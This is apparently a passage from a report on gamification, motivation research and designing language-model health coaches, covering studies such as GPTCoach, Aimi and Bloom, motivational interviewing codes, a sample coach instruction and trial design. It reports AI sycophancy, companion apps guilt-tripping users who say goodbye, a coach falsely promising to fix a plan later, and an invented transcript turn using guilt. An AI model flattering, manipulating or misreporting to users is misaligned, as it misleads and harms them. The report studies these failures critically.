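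### Where motivation fell, and where it didn't move

In *Assessing the effects of gamification in the classroom* (2015), Hanus and Fox followed two university courses with the same curriculum for 16 weeks. One course also had badges and a leaderboard. Over time, its students became less motivated, satisfied and empowered than those in the other course. They also scored lower on the final exam, which the statistical analysis linked to their lower intrinsic motivation.

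Self-determination theory predicts this pattern, and the study lasted much longer than a laboratory session. However, it covered only two courses, and any other difference between them, such as a livelier group of students, could have contributed. Li and colleagues cite the study as an example of what happens when students feel forced to take part, whereas people who use a habit app have at least chosen to install it.

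Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, tested game features separately instead of bundling them. They asked 273 people to look at 15 abstract paintings online and type in words ("tags") for the mood of each one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a plain version or to one with either points, levels or a leaderboard. They invented the rivals on the leaderboard so that everyone had the same chance of climbing it.

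| Average | Plain | Points | Levels | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 54 | 64 | 73 | 76 |
| Quality of tags (1 to 3) | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Feeling competent (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People with a leaderboard wrote about 40 per cent more tags than people with the plain version, and the quality was no worse. But none of the game elements reliably changed how competent people felt or how much they enjoyed the task. Mekler and colleagues conclude that the elements worked as outside incentives. They suggest that points didn't make anyone feel capable because nobody knew how many tags counted as good.

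Control-oriented people didn't react differently to the points from autonomy-oriented people, unlike in the experiment that paid students £1 a puzzle. Perhaps points that buy nothing are too weak to feel like pressure. The study took about 22 minutes, so it can't show what happens when the points lose their novelty. Still, it suggests that designers can use points to get more of something countable for a short time without doing much harm. Points alone probably won't help users enjoy the activity or feel competent at it.

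### What people complain about online

Students in a gamified course are in a different situation from a person counting calories at home. Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Living well?*, studied posts on X by users of five high-earning fitness apps. They collected 58,881 posts, kept 13,799 that contained negative language, and used software to group these into topics. They then read 20 typical posts from each topic.

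Many of the complaints were about targets the app had calculated. One user reported that the app had set a target of minus 700 calories a day to reach their goal weight. Another couldn't find a way to enter breastfeeding, which uses a lot of energy. Other users resented reminders to log their meals, and one didn't want to record dinner because they were ashamed of having eaten a pizza. Someone who had run a personal best in a training half-marathon was upset that their phone had died and the run wasn't recorded, and wrote that it shouldn't matter "but does".

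These posts show that such reactions happen and what can trigger them, but not how common they are, because Sheen and colleagues searched for negative posts and left out contented users. Their word filter could also have classed good news about weight "loss" as a complaint, and many of the posts were jokes. Most concerned MyFitnessPal, so they reveal more about tracking food than about tracking runs. The researchers also didn't measure how motivated these people were before they installed the app.

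Even so, a designer can act on some of them without knowing how common they are. An app should never display a negative calorie target, and a simple check would prevent it. Sheen and colleagues also cite research in which people with eating disorders said such apps worsened their fixation on numbers, so a coach that deals with food should be able to work without showing numbers.

### Three runs out of five, in practice

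Suppose the runner's app converts her 60 per cent into a "C-". The grade doesn't show that she ran once more than last week, and it depends on how many runs she planned. If she had planned three, the same week would have earned an A, so the easiest way to improve her grade is to plan fewer runs. Some of Butler's pupils seem to have taken a similar shortcut, since those who expected grades wrote more short words and fewer long ones.

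A rank has a different problem, because it can change even when her running stays the same. If she does three runs again next week while the others are off work and running more, she might drop from fourteenth to eighteenth. Corpus, Ogle and Love-Geiger (2006) note that knowing how you compare with others can be useful, but that people welcome the information more when they come out ahead. An app that ranks all its users will always have half of them in the bottom half. If she wants some competition, she could try to beat her own past weeks, or join a small group of runners at her level and leave whenever she likes. Inventing rivals for her, as Mekler and colleagues did, would be dishonest outside an experiment.

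A plain record, such as "Monday 5 km, Saturday 7 km, Sunday 4 km", avoids both problems. It suits someone who runs for pleasure and likes to look back occasionally. But she has to notice for herself that she keeps missing the same days, and adding "three of five planned" makes that easier to see. Since she chose the plan, the comparison uses her own standard, and she can change the plan if it was wrong.

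A comment can include the record and also ask about the obstacle:

> You ran three times this week, once more than last week. Tuesday and Thursday didn't happen. What got in the way?

If she replies that both meetings ran late, the coach can suggest moving those runs to the morning. This follows Guskey's advice, drawn from early research by Benjamin Bloom, to mention what went well, what needs to improve and how to improve it. The coach leaves the "how" until she has answered because the cause is unknown until then.

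The research only partly supports this message. Butler's comments gave children a specific suggestion and never asked them to explain anything. Answering a question also takes more effort than reading a grade, and "three of five" is enough for a user who just wants the numbers.

For most coaches, the safest default is to compare the user's progress with the plan and add a short comment, without a letter grade or rank, even for users who want to know more. Points are worth offering for a few weeks at a time on dull tasks where quantity matters, such as clearing a backlog of receipts. If a company insists on an overall score, it could show the comment first and let users tap to see the number.

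### When to give a plain verdict

Sometimes a person needs to know whether something is good enough, and a coach that only describes progress can mislead her. Take a student whose chemistry exam is nine days away. Her practice marks have risen from 41 to 45, and the pass mark is 60. "You're four marks up!" is true and encouraging, but it could cost her the exam. A better message would be:

> Your last three practice papers averaged 45, and you need 60 to pass. The exam is in nine days, so at the moment you'd probably fail. You're losing most of your marks on organic chemistry. Would you like to spend this week on that, or find out whether you can sit the exam later?

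This is a verdict, but it is about her readiness for a particular exam and uses a standard she can look up. It also gives her something to do next. Guskey argues that grades can be useful in this way when they describe where a student is now and come with guidance.

Safety is an even clearer case. If a user tells an AI coach that he has missed two doses of a blood thinner, the coach should say that this can be dangerous and that he should call his doctor or pharmacist now. It can ask what got in the way after he has called.

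The coach should also answer direct questions directly. If the runner asks whether she is ready for a half-marathon in three weeks and her longest run is seven kilometres, the coach should tell her that she isn't, and why. It should say just as plainly when the evidence is weak. If the student has done only one practice paper, at midnight while she had a cold, the coach should suggest another before she decides to postpone the exam.

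## Getting a language model to coach in a supportive way

A language model can imitate a supportive coach fairly well if developers guide it step by step. In two studies, experts rated such programs about as skilled as beginners in a counselling style in which the counsellor asks before advising. There is little evidence so far that users exercise more as a result. A program built to be supportive may also tell users what they want to hear, which can keep them from reaching the goals they set.

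### Why chatbots give advice too soon

If our runner types "I keep missing my Tuesday runs" into a general chatbot, she may well get a list of tips. A good human coach would be more likely to ask what happens on Tuesdays. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to training. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and answer questions, then adjust them using people's ratings of single replies. A list of tips looks helpful straight away, but a good question may not prove useful until several messages later.

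The researchers interviewed 12 health professionals, including coaches, personal trainers and physical therapists, and 10 people who might use a coach. The professionals all described leaving the client in charge. One said a coach is "more in the passenger seat". They did this because clients often ignore plans they are handed, and because early advice may not fit clients' lives, as when a doctor recommends swimming to someone who has no pool nearby. The professionals shared what they knew only after learning enough about the client. But they expected something different from software. One who insisted "We're not advice givers" thought an AI could help "come up with some solutions".

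### Motivational interviewing and its codes

Several of the professionals mentioned motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and asks permission before advising. The two first build trust, then agree on a focus, explore reasons for change, and make a plan. The counsellor listens for and encourages "change talk", such as "I miss feeling fit". She doesn't argue with or dwell on "sustain talk", such as "I'm too tired after work".

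In motivational interviewing (MI), the counsellor steers the client, though gently. That is fine if the runner chose the goal herself, but harder to defend if her employer set a step target and pays for a coach that draws out her reasons for meeting it.

Trained coders check whether a counsellor follows the style by labelling what she says in a transcript. Two common manuals are the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) and the simpler Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). The table shows the main labels.

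| Code | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What happens on Tuesdays?" | Fits MI |
| Closed question | "Did you run on Tuesday?" | Acceptable, but open questions are better |
| Simple reflection | "Tuesdays are difficult." | Fits MI |
| Complex reflection, which adds a meaning she hadn't put into words | "You miss having an hour to yourself." | Fits MI |
| Affirmation | "You went out on Saturday in the rain." | Fits MI |
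| Emphasising autonomy | "You decide how many runs to plan." | Fits MI |
| Advice with permission | "Would you like an idea? You could run at lunchtime." | Fits MI |
| Giving information | "You ran three times this week." | Neutral |
| Advice without permission | "Run at lunchtime instead." | Breaks MI |
| Confronting | "You weren't too tired for television." | Breaks MI |

### How GPTCoach steers each reply

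GPTCoach runs on GPT-4 and holds the first session of Active Choices, an established exercise programme from Stanford. With ordinary instructions, the model wandered off the subject and kept giving advice that nobody had asked for. The researchers therefore split the work on each reply into separate steps:

1. The model checks whether the conversation has covered the current topic, such as past experience, obstacles or goals. It moves to the next topic only if it has.
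2. It picks one of 11 MI strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting or advising with permission.
3. It writes a reply that uses this strategy.
4. It decides whether data from the user's watch would improve the reply. If so, it fetches the data and shows a chart.

To test whether the steps mattered, the researchers took the openings of real conversations and added simulated messages about different obstacles to exercise. GPTCoach and GPT-4 each replied to all 160. GPT-4 had the same basic instruction but not the steps. An experienced coder labelled the replies without knowing which program had written each one.

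| Replies that contained | GPT-4 without the steps | GPTCoach |
|---|---|---|
| A question | 20.0% | 98.1% |
| Advice without permission | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| Advice with permission | 35.0% | 0.6% |

The steps clearly changed GPTCoach's style, perhaps too much. Nearly every reply contained a question, and GPTCoach hardly ever offered advice, even with permission.

Sixteen people then used GPTCoach for one session each. They felt supported (4.8 out of 5) and mostly didn't think it gave unsolicited advice. Human coders found that only 6.7 per cent of its labelled behaviour was inconsistent with MI. However, it asked about eight questions for every reflection, and its messages were two to three times as long as the users'. When people said they wanted to change, it often encouraged or advised them instead of exploring why. One coder compared it to a counsellor in training. One participant found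 the questions "rapid fire", and several wanted more specific advice. A single session with a researcher watching can't show whether anyone went on to exercise more.

### A program, a beginner and a script

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) compares an AI coach, Aimi, with a human coach and an older kind of program that used a fixed script and answer buttons. Aimi runs on the model Llama 3.3 and plans each reply before writing it. The human coach had taken a short course in motivational interviewing (MI). Eighteen adults in Singapore had a typed session of about 20 minutes with each of the three, and an MI expert coded the transcripts.

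| Median | Aimi | Human beginner | Scripted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Questions that were open | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Reflections that were complex | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Coach behaviour consistent with MI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Client's relevant statements that favoured change | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall rating of the coach (1 to 7) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

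Aimi differed reliably from the human coach only in its share of open questions and in how much change talk it drew out. Even the change talk is weak evidence, because the participants were role-playing an inactive person, and 12 of the 18 actually met the recommended level of exercise. The expert was also the only coder, and with 18 people the study could easily have missed real differences.

The scripted program's perfect score for consistency shows a weakness in that measure. A program that never confronts anyone or gives unwanted advice can score 100 per cent even if it ignores everything the user says.

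Participants' ratings of the three coaches didn't differ reliably. Many disliked Aimi's reflections, which had earned it good marks from the expert. "The coach repeated my sentences all the time to agree with me," one complained. Another asked for a suggestion and got it phrased as a question. That takes the rule about permission too far, since someone who asks for advice has already given permission. A developer who trains a model to maximise its MI score could easily end up with a coach like this.

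### Four weeks with Bloom

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar coach in daily life with 54 adults who owned an Apple Watch and wanted to be more active. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, used an app with "Beebo", a GPT-4o chatbot that talked through each week's plan, moved workouts on request and wrote personal notifications. The other 28 used an app without a language model, where they made plans from a menu, typed answers to the same reflective questions and received standard notifications. Both apps showed a garden that grew as people completed their plans.

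| Result | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
|---|---|---|
| People active for at least 150 minutes a week, before | 31% | 41% |
| People active for at least 150 minutes a week, during the study | 74% | 71% |
| Completion of planned activity | 87% | 83% |
| Change in belief that one's activity is good for one's health (five-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Change in how enjoyable exercise seems (five-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
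| Change in confidence about exercising regularly (five-point scale) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Activity rose in both groups, by about 1,680 steps a day on average. The increase was somewhat larger in the group without Beebo, and the group with Beebo sustained its activity slightly better over the four weeks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to detect modest differences. It also had no group without an app, and it paid participants at least $126, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from either app.

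The evidence for Beebo comes mainly from the interviews. People who had used it described enjoying exercise more, counting gardening as activity and being kinder to themselves after a missed workout. They often credited its gentle tone. One said, "I didn't feel guilty." Self-determination theory would predict these benefits, but the surveys support them less strongly. Enjoyment rose by only a tenth of a point more with Beebo than without it, and the researchers didn't run significance tests on the survey results. The greater self-compassion appears only in the interviews.

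The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Beebo's tone from that of everything else it did. A blunter Beebo that rescheduled workouts just as easily might have done equally well. Participants in both groups said that the plans, notifications and garden did the most to hold them accountable, and those with Beebo valued it mainly for adjusting the plan. Likewise, in Schimpf's trial, a written questionnaire did almost as well as an AI coach.

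### A coach that accepts every excuse

Some of Beebo's users thought it was too soft. One said that it "was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan. Another complained that it accepted whatever they proposed, which no good trainer would do.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had said yes. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases.

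In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic model became about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The experiment was about conflicts rather than goals, but a coach could do similar damage by assuring a runner that each missed session was sensible.

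Asking a model to be warm may make it more sycophantic. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in medical conversations, cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher. According to its title, training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". A developer who makes a coach friendlier should therefore check that it still corrects mistakes.

A coach can disagree with someone and still support her autonomy. Autonomy requires that she endorse her own choices, and she can't properly do that if the coach has hidden the consequences. Suppose the runner has entered a half-marathon and wants to drop her long runs. If she knows that this makes finishing unlikely and prefers to have her Sundays free, the choice is hers. But the coach has in effect made the choice for her if she drops the runs because the coach said she would be fine.

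But a coach that treats every change of plan as an excuse would be just as bad. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human–AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 38 students who used an AI wellbeing coach for a week. Thirty adjusted or rejected some of its suggestions. One, for instance, said a nine o'clock deadline put them under pressure. The researchers recommend treating such negotiation as a sign of engagement.

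A coach usually can't tell from one message whether the runner is avoiding a run or making a sensible adjustment, and it doesn't need to. It can make the change and, if that puts her goal at risk, tell her so. If she keeps dropping the same run, it can point that out, as in the message about the missed Tuesdays.

### When the user says goodbye

People prefer a model that takes their side, and developers train models on what people prefer. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives developers little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

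Some companion apps, which offer a virtual friend or partner, pressure people to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations with six popular apps and end each one by saying goodbye. In 37 per cent of cases, the app replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though it were physically holding them back.

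In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The anger was a form of reactance, and some people presumably stayed just long enough to object. The same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that measures only time in the app would count the longer chats as a success.

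The evidence that business models cause this language is circumstantial. Most of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or extra purchases, so their companies benefit when people stay. But the audit recorded only what the apps wrote, and a model trained on human conversation might write clingy goodbyes without anyone intending it. Whatever the cause, a coaching company should make sure its app ends the conversation when a user says "Bye".

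### The user who asks for a drill sergeant

Some users want a tough coach. In *Characteristics and perceived suitability of artificial intelligence-driven sports coaches*, Dindorf, Dully and colleagues (2025) showed about 200 people recruited through German sports clubs how six AI coaches would respond to someone whose training was going badly. Participants rated how much they would want each coach for themselves, from 1 to 5. A military-style coach averaged 3.34. Two calm, mindful coaches scored a little higher (3.51 and 3.57), a data-minded coach scored highest (3.68), and a joking coach scored lowest (2.15).

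Plenty of people can imagine training with a stern coach, though it wasn't the favourite. People with a strong fear of failure rated the stern coach lower than people with little fear did, but they also rated three of the other coaches lower. Nobody trained with any of these coaches. In the small GymBuddy study, where people did try a controlling coach, they liked it least but put in more effort.

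People's preferences can also change with their mood. One GPTCoach participant asked for a "taskmaster" but added that "you would want this kindness" on days when you already feel you haven't done enough.

An adult should be able to choose a strict coach, but she should know what she is choosing. The coach can first show a runner two or three sample messages and ask when she wants to receive them, perhaps only on days she plans to run. It can then write, "You said Tuesday, no excuses. It's six o'clock and it's dry. Shoes on." This would count as controlling language on any checklist, but she chose this style and planned the run herself.

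There should be limits that she can't switch off. The coach shouldn't insult her body or her worth as a person, and it should never push her to run through an injury or to eat less as a punishment. Bloom's safety filters checked for five kinds of harm, including motivation based on guilt or low self-worth.

A user who has chosen a strict tone should be able to leave it easily. Typing "ease off" could restore the normal tone immediately, without the coach asking why. The strict tone could also end after two weeks unless the user renews it, and stop at once if the user mentions being ill, injured or distressed. If the user asks the coach to be cruel, it can decline and offer to be blunt about the plan instead.

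### A sample instruction

Developers usually guide a model with a written instruction that it receives before every conversation. Research on MI suggests several things to put in it. The instruction in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that ending every reply with a question can seem mechanical. The scoring guide in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) marks a coach down for "you should", cheerleading, several questions at once, and giving advice to someone who is upset. An instruction for the runner's coach might read:

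> You are an AI running coach. Help the user work towards goals she has chosen. Find out what she wants and what gets in the way before you suggest anything. Ask one question at a time, and don't end every reply with a question. Ask before giving advice, but if she asks for it, give it straight away. Show that you have understood her, but don't keep repeating her words. Keep most replies under 60 words. If she wants to change the plan, change it. If the change puts her goal at risk, tell her once, explain why and let her decide. Don't praise a plan just because she likes it. If the same problem comes up three weeks in a row, point it out and ask what she'd like to do. If she may be in danger, for example from chest pain, a worsening injury, eating very little or thoughts of harming herself, stop coaching and tell her plainly what worries you and who can help. Don't use guilt, threats or insults,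 and don't suggest that you'll be disappointed. When she says goodbye, say goodbye. Never say you have changed the plan until the change has gone through.

The last line is there because Beebo sometimes promised to fix a failed change later, which it had no way of doing.

GPT-4's results without the extra steps suggest that an instruction alone may not be enough. Newer models may need less help, but a team should check this in its own transcripts. Bloom also used a separate check to find harmful messages and rewrite them before users saw them. It caught at least 95 per cent of the harmful examples in the researchers' tests, but one user grew tired of it telling her to see a doctor whenever she felt unwell.

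### Auditing a transcript

The table applies a simplified version of the MI codes to ten messages from an invented Sunday check-in. The runner has done three of her five runs. Her longest run so far is 7 kilometres, and her half-marathon is eight weeks away.

| Turn | What has just happened | Coach's message | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check-in begins | "You ran on Monday, Saturday and Sunday. How was the week?" | Information; open question |
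| 2 | She mentions two late meetings | "The meetings ran over and you got home late." | Simple reflection |
| 3 | She is annoyed at missing the same days again | "It bothers you because these runs matter to you." | Complex reflection |
| 4 | She says she used to love running before work | "You should move both runs to the morning." | Advice without permission |
| 5 | She says that would mean getting up at five | "That's too early for you. What did you like about those runs?" | Simple reflection; open question |
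| 6 | She asks if she can drop her long runs and still finish the race | "It's completely up to you. You know your body best." | Emphasising autonomy |
| 7 | She drops the long runs | "Would you like an idea for Tuesday and Thursday?" | Closed question |
| 8 | She says yes | "You could run for 20 minutes at lunchtime." | Advice with permission |
| 9 | She agrees to try Tuesday only | "Tuesday lunchtime, then, and Thursday off. You can change that any time." | Simple reflection; emphasising autonomy |
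| 10 | She says goodnight | "Leaving already? I was hoping to hear about your weekend." | Closed question |

The coach used four reflections, one of them complex, and asked four questions, two of them open. That is one reflection per question, slightly better than Aimi's median. If closed questions count as acceptable, 11 of the 13 codes are consistent with MI, one is neutral, and one is inconsistent. The inconsistent share is about 8 per cent, close to GPTCoach's 6.7 per cent.

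Even so, this coach should fail the audit. Turn 4 is a fairly small mistake, because the runner could say no. In turn 6 she asked a factual question and the coach replied with a compliment, and she then dropped the training she most needed. In turn 10 the coach uses guilt to keep her talking. Someone working only from the labels could pass the messages in turns 6 and 10.

Better versions aren't much longer. In turn 4 the coach could have asked what she loved about those morning runs, as it eventually did. In turn 6 it could have written:

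> Probably not. Your longest run is 7 km and the race is 21. You could move the long run to Saturday, skip it and accept that you may not finish, or enter a shorter race. Which would you prefer?

Turn 10 needed only "Goodnight."

An audit should therefore check, in addition to the MI codes, whether the coach gave the user the facts she needed, including unwelcome ones, and whether it accepted "no" or "goodbye" the first time. A serious failure on either should outweigh a good percentage on the MI codes.

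A language model can do some of the coding, but its results may differ from a person's. Jörke's team had a model code the GPTCoach conversations using a different manual from the human coders', and it labelled 15.9 per cent of the behaviour as breaking MI, more than twice the human coders' figure. A person should still read a sample of the transcripts, especially those in which the user had a bad week, asked for the truth or tried to leave.

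## Testing whether the tool helps people reach their goals

Companies usually judge a feature by how often people open the app, how long their streaks are and how many still subscribe after a few months. In a running app, a controlling feature can raise all three numbers even if users run no more than before or lose interest in running. To learn whether a feature helps, a company has to measure users' progress toward their goals, compare users who have the feature with similar users who don't, and see what people do after the feature is removed.

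### Why usage figures mislead

Suppose an app warns our runner at ten at night that she is about to lose her streak. She opens it, logs a walk round the block as a run and goes to bed. She hasn't run, but the company has gained an app open, a longer streak and an active subscriber.

A trial in South Carolina shows that how much people use a tool doesn't always match how much it helps them. In *Harnessing technology and gamification to increase adult physical activity*, Monroe, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave 116 inactive adults a Fitbit, a step goal and a website for 12 weeks. The participants had signed up in 24 teams of friends, relatives or coworkers. Half the teams, chosen at random, also competed on a leaderboard and had to meet weekly challenges to keep a virtual shoe on a walking trail.

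People with the game wore their Fitbits about 0.3 days a week more, and were more likely to wear them every day even after the programme ended. But separate accelerometers, which everyone wore for a week at a time, showed no significant difference between the groups in how much their steps increased. The Fitbits themselves recorded more steps with the game (7,988 a day against 7,041), but that difference wasn't significant after adjustment either. Monroe and colleagues think the game helped while it lasted. A company that looked only at how often people wore the device would have been much more confident that the game worked than the evidence justifies.

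Streak length can also change a lot while behaviour barely changes. Moldon and colleagues found that after GitHub removed its streak counters, the proportion of two-week streaks that lasted more than 100 days fell from 4.4 to 2.0 per cent, while the share of contributions made at weekends fell only from 21.9 to 21.8 per cent.

### Setting up the test

If the company behind the runner's coach wants to know whether a weekly streak helps, it should first name the outcome users came for. For the runner, that is runs completed each week. For someone learning Spanish, it might be how well he manages a five-minute conversation with a stranger, not how many lessons he finishes.

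*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) recommends an outcome that researchers can measure for everyone, including people who drop out. A gym's entry records work for this. Step counts often don't, because people have to sync a device and more motivated people may do so more reliably. Optional tests have the same problem. In Peru, streak messages made pupils more likely to take the maths test. The company could ask users at sign-up whether it may keep collecting data on their runs from their watches until the study ends, even if they delete the app.

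The company also needs to know whether people feel pressured and why they run. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* notes that someone may find an exercise app engaging without feeling any more willing to exercise. It therefore recommends separate scales for the app, the activity and the rest of the user's life. The table also includes a questionnaire widely used in exercise research.

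| What the company wants to know | Published scale |
|---|---|
| Did she choose the tool willingly, and does she expect to manage it? | Autonomy and Competence in Technology Adoption (ACTA) |
| Does using the app make her feel capable and free to choose? | TENS-Interface |
| Does a task such as tracking runs do so? | TENS-Task |
| Does exercise itself do so? | Psychological Need Satisfaction in Exercise Scale (PNSES) |
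| Why does she exercise? | Behavioral Regulation in Exercise Questionnaire (BREQ), or the Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire (TSRQ), which has versions for other goals |
| Does the tool take up too much of her life? | TENS-Life |

The ACTA and TENS scales are fairly new, and their developers say they need more validation. The BREQ is better established. Song, Li and Li (2026), in *Autonomous motivation moderates the relationship between fitness application usage and exercise behavior*, show how to turn it into a single index:

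2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

If the runner averages 3 for enjoyment, 4 for valuing exercise, 2 for guilt and 1 for outside pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 4, her index is (2 × 3) + 4 − 2 − (2 × 1) = 6. The company should also report the four scores separately, because changes can cancel out in the index. If her enjoyment and her sense of outside pressure both rose by a point, her index would still be 6.

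A team that writes its own questions should test them first. Legate and colleagues planned to measure felt pressure with three questions, but the answers weren't consistent enough across the three, so they dropped one question under a rule they had set in advance.

Next, the company should randomly assign users to have the streak or not, and keep everything else the same so it knows what made the difference. It can test two features together by giving a quarter of users neither, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second, and a quarter both. Every user then counts towards both comparisons, but finding out whether one feature changes the other's effect takes far more people. If users compete in teams, the company should assign whole teams, as Monroe and colleagues did, and recruit more people, because teammates tend to behave alike.

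### Switching the feature off

The last step is a withdrawal test, in which the company removes the feature and keeps measuring progress toward the goal. A runner who loses her streak counter, for example, can choose whether to keep running. This applies Deci's free-choice measure outside the laboratory, and the test can last eight weeks instead of eight minutes. It is a less pure measure of free choice than Deci's, because the runner knows her watch is still recording.

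Users could be in one of three groups:

- No streak for 20 weeks.
- A streak for 12 weeks, then none for eight.
- A streak for all 20 weeks.

The group without a streak is essential as a baseline for the people who lose theirs. If those people go back to running as much as the baseline group, the streak's benefit has ended, but it has done no lasting harm. If they run less than the baseline group, the streak may have undermined their motivation. Comparing them with their own past can't show whether the streak was responsible, because they might run less in November anyway. The group that keeps the streak shows whether it still has an effect after the first three months.

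The company should tell users at the start that some features will come and go, and get their agreement. It should collect the data on users' runs before sending a final questionnaire, since "How often did you run this week?" is itself a check-in. If the test covers the whole coach and not just the streak, reminders, check-ins and emails have to stop too. The company shouldn't withdraw anything people rely on for their safety, such as medication reminders.

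### What people did after support ended

Exercise programmes often work for a while and then stop. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes on more than 60,000 members of an American gym chain. During the four weeks, 45 per cent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9 to 27 per cent, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect afterwards. The most effective programme during the four weeks gave people tiny rewards for returning after a missed workout. Impartial judges had failed to predict which programmes would do best.

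Some of the benefit of the programmes that had worked still carried over, in proportions similar to those in earlier research. But small remaining effects are hard to detect, even in a study this large, because each of the 54 programmes had only a fraction of the participants.

The drop after a gym challenge looks steeper. In *Who stays for the after party?*, Furman and Volz (2026) followed members of three Minnesota fitness studios through an eight-week contest to lose fat or gain muscle for cash prizes. To qualify, people had to attend at least three classes a week for six of the weeks. Booking records for 88 of them showed an average of 2.73 classes a week before the contest, 3.61 during it and 2.54 afterwards. Attendance fell less among people who exercised because they enjoyed it, as self-determination theory predicts.

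After the contest, people who had attended often beforehand went to about half a class a week less than they used to, while those who had attended less returned to roughly their old level. The contest may have undermined motivation in the people who had the most of it. But people selected for attending unusually often over two months are likely to attend less later anyway, and the contest ran from January to March, when many people are keeping New Year's resolutions. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate these explanations.

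Other trials had more hopeful results. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity*, Mazeas and colleagues combined randomised trials that measured activity 12 to 24 weeks after a gamified programme ended. The remaining benefit was 0.09 and not significant in the main analysis, but 0.15 and significant in a robustness check. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity*, a review of trials with heart patients, found a benefit of 0.20 about two and a half months after the programmes ended. In *Effectiveness of mHealth-Based Gamified Interventions on Physical Activity in Older Adults*, step counts mostly remained higher during follow-up, though some of the studies had no comparison group.

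*Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity* reports a trial with American veterans who were overweight or had obesity. Veterans who had a game and support from someone they knew went from about 6,010 steps a day to 7,040 early on, then back to 6,210 after the programme ended. Those who also stood to lose money if they missed their goals went from about 6,110 to 7,760, and were still at 6,960 afterwards. These are unadjusted averages, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if financial incentives simply undermined motivation.

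These averages are evidence against the idea that games and rewards generally leave people less active than before. They fit the theory's narrower claim better, since many participants were inactive and perhaps had little enjoyment of exercise to lose. Few of the trials measured enjoyment, so they can't show whether people who already loved exercise reacted differently.

A company that has already removed a feature for everyone can still learn something about the effect by repeating its analysis with false removal dates. Moldon and colleagues did this with their GitHub data, as if the counters had disappeared in some other week of 2016. No earlier week had as large a drop in weekend work as the real one, but some later weeks did, including in September and October. This is a good reason to use a randomised comparison group if possible.

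### How many users a test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, which means missing a real effect one time in five. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

The 16 comes from two requirements. By the usual standard, a result is significant if the difference between the groups is at least 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. To reach that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in all. In units of *d*, the standard error is √(2/*n*), so *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives 15.7 / *d*², and Lehr rounds the 15.7 up to 16.

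| Difference to detect | *d* | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure, controlling against supportive article | 0.40 | 100 |
| Progress, AI coach against no help | 0.33 | about 150 |
| Defiance, controlling against supportive article | 0.16 | about 600 |
| Progress, AI coach against questionnaire | 0.08 | 2,500 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Effects on feelings may also take fewer people to detect than effects on behaviour, so a company could learn that a message annoys people long before it could tell whether the message makes them run less.

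Schimpf and colleagues analysed data from a little over 100 people per group. Their trial had about a 67 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.33 and a 9 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.08. So its finding of no significant difference between the AI coach and the questionnaire does not rule out a small advantage for either.

With a dozen users, six in each group, the rule gives *d* = 4 / √6, or about 1.6. If users' weekly runs have a standard deviation of 2, the coach would have to add more than three runs a week for the test to detect the effect reliably. A study this small can reach significance only if the observed *d* is at least 1.29, so if the true effect were 0.33, any significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it almost fourfold. The simulations in *How big a sample do I need?* also show that, with a true effect of 0.3, averages vary widely between samples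 of 10 or 20 people per group and become stable only at about 80 or more.

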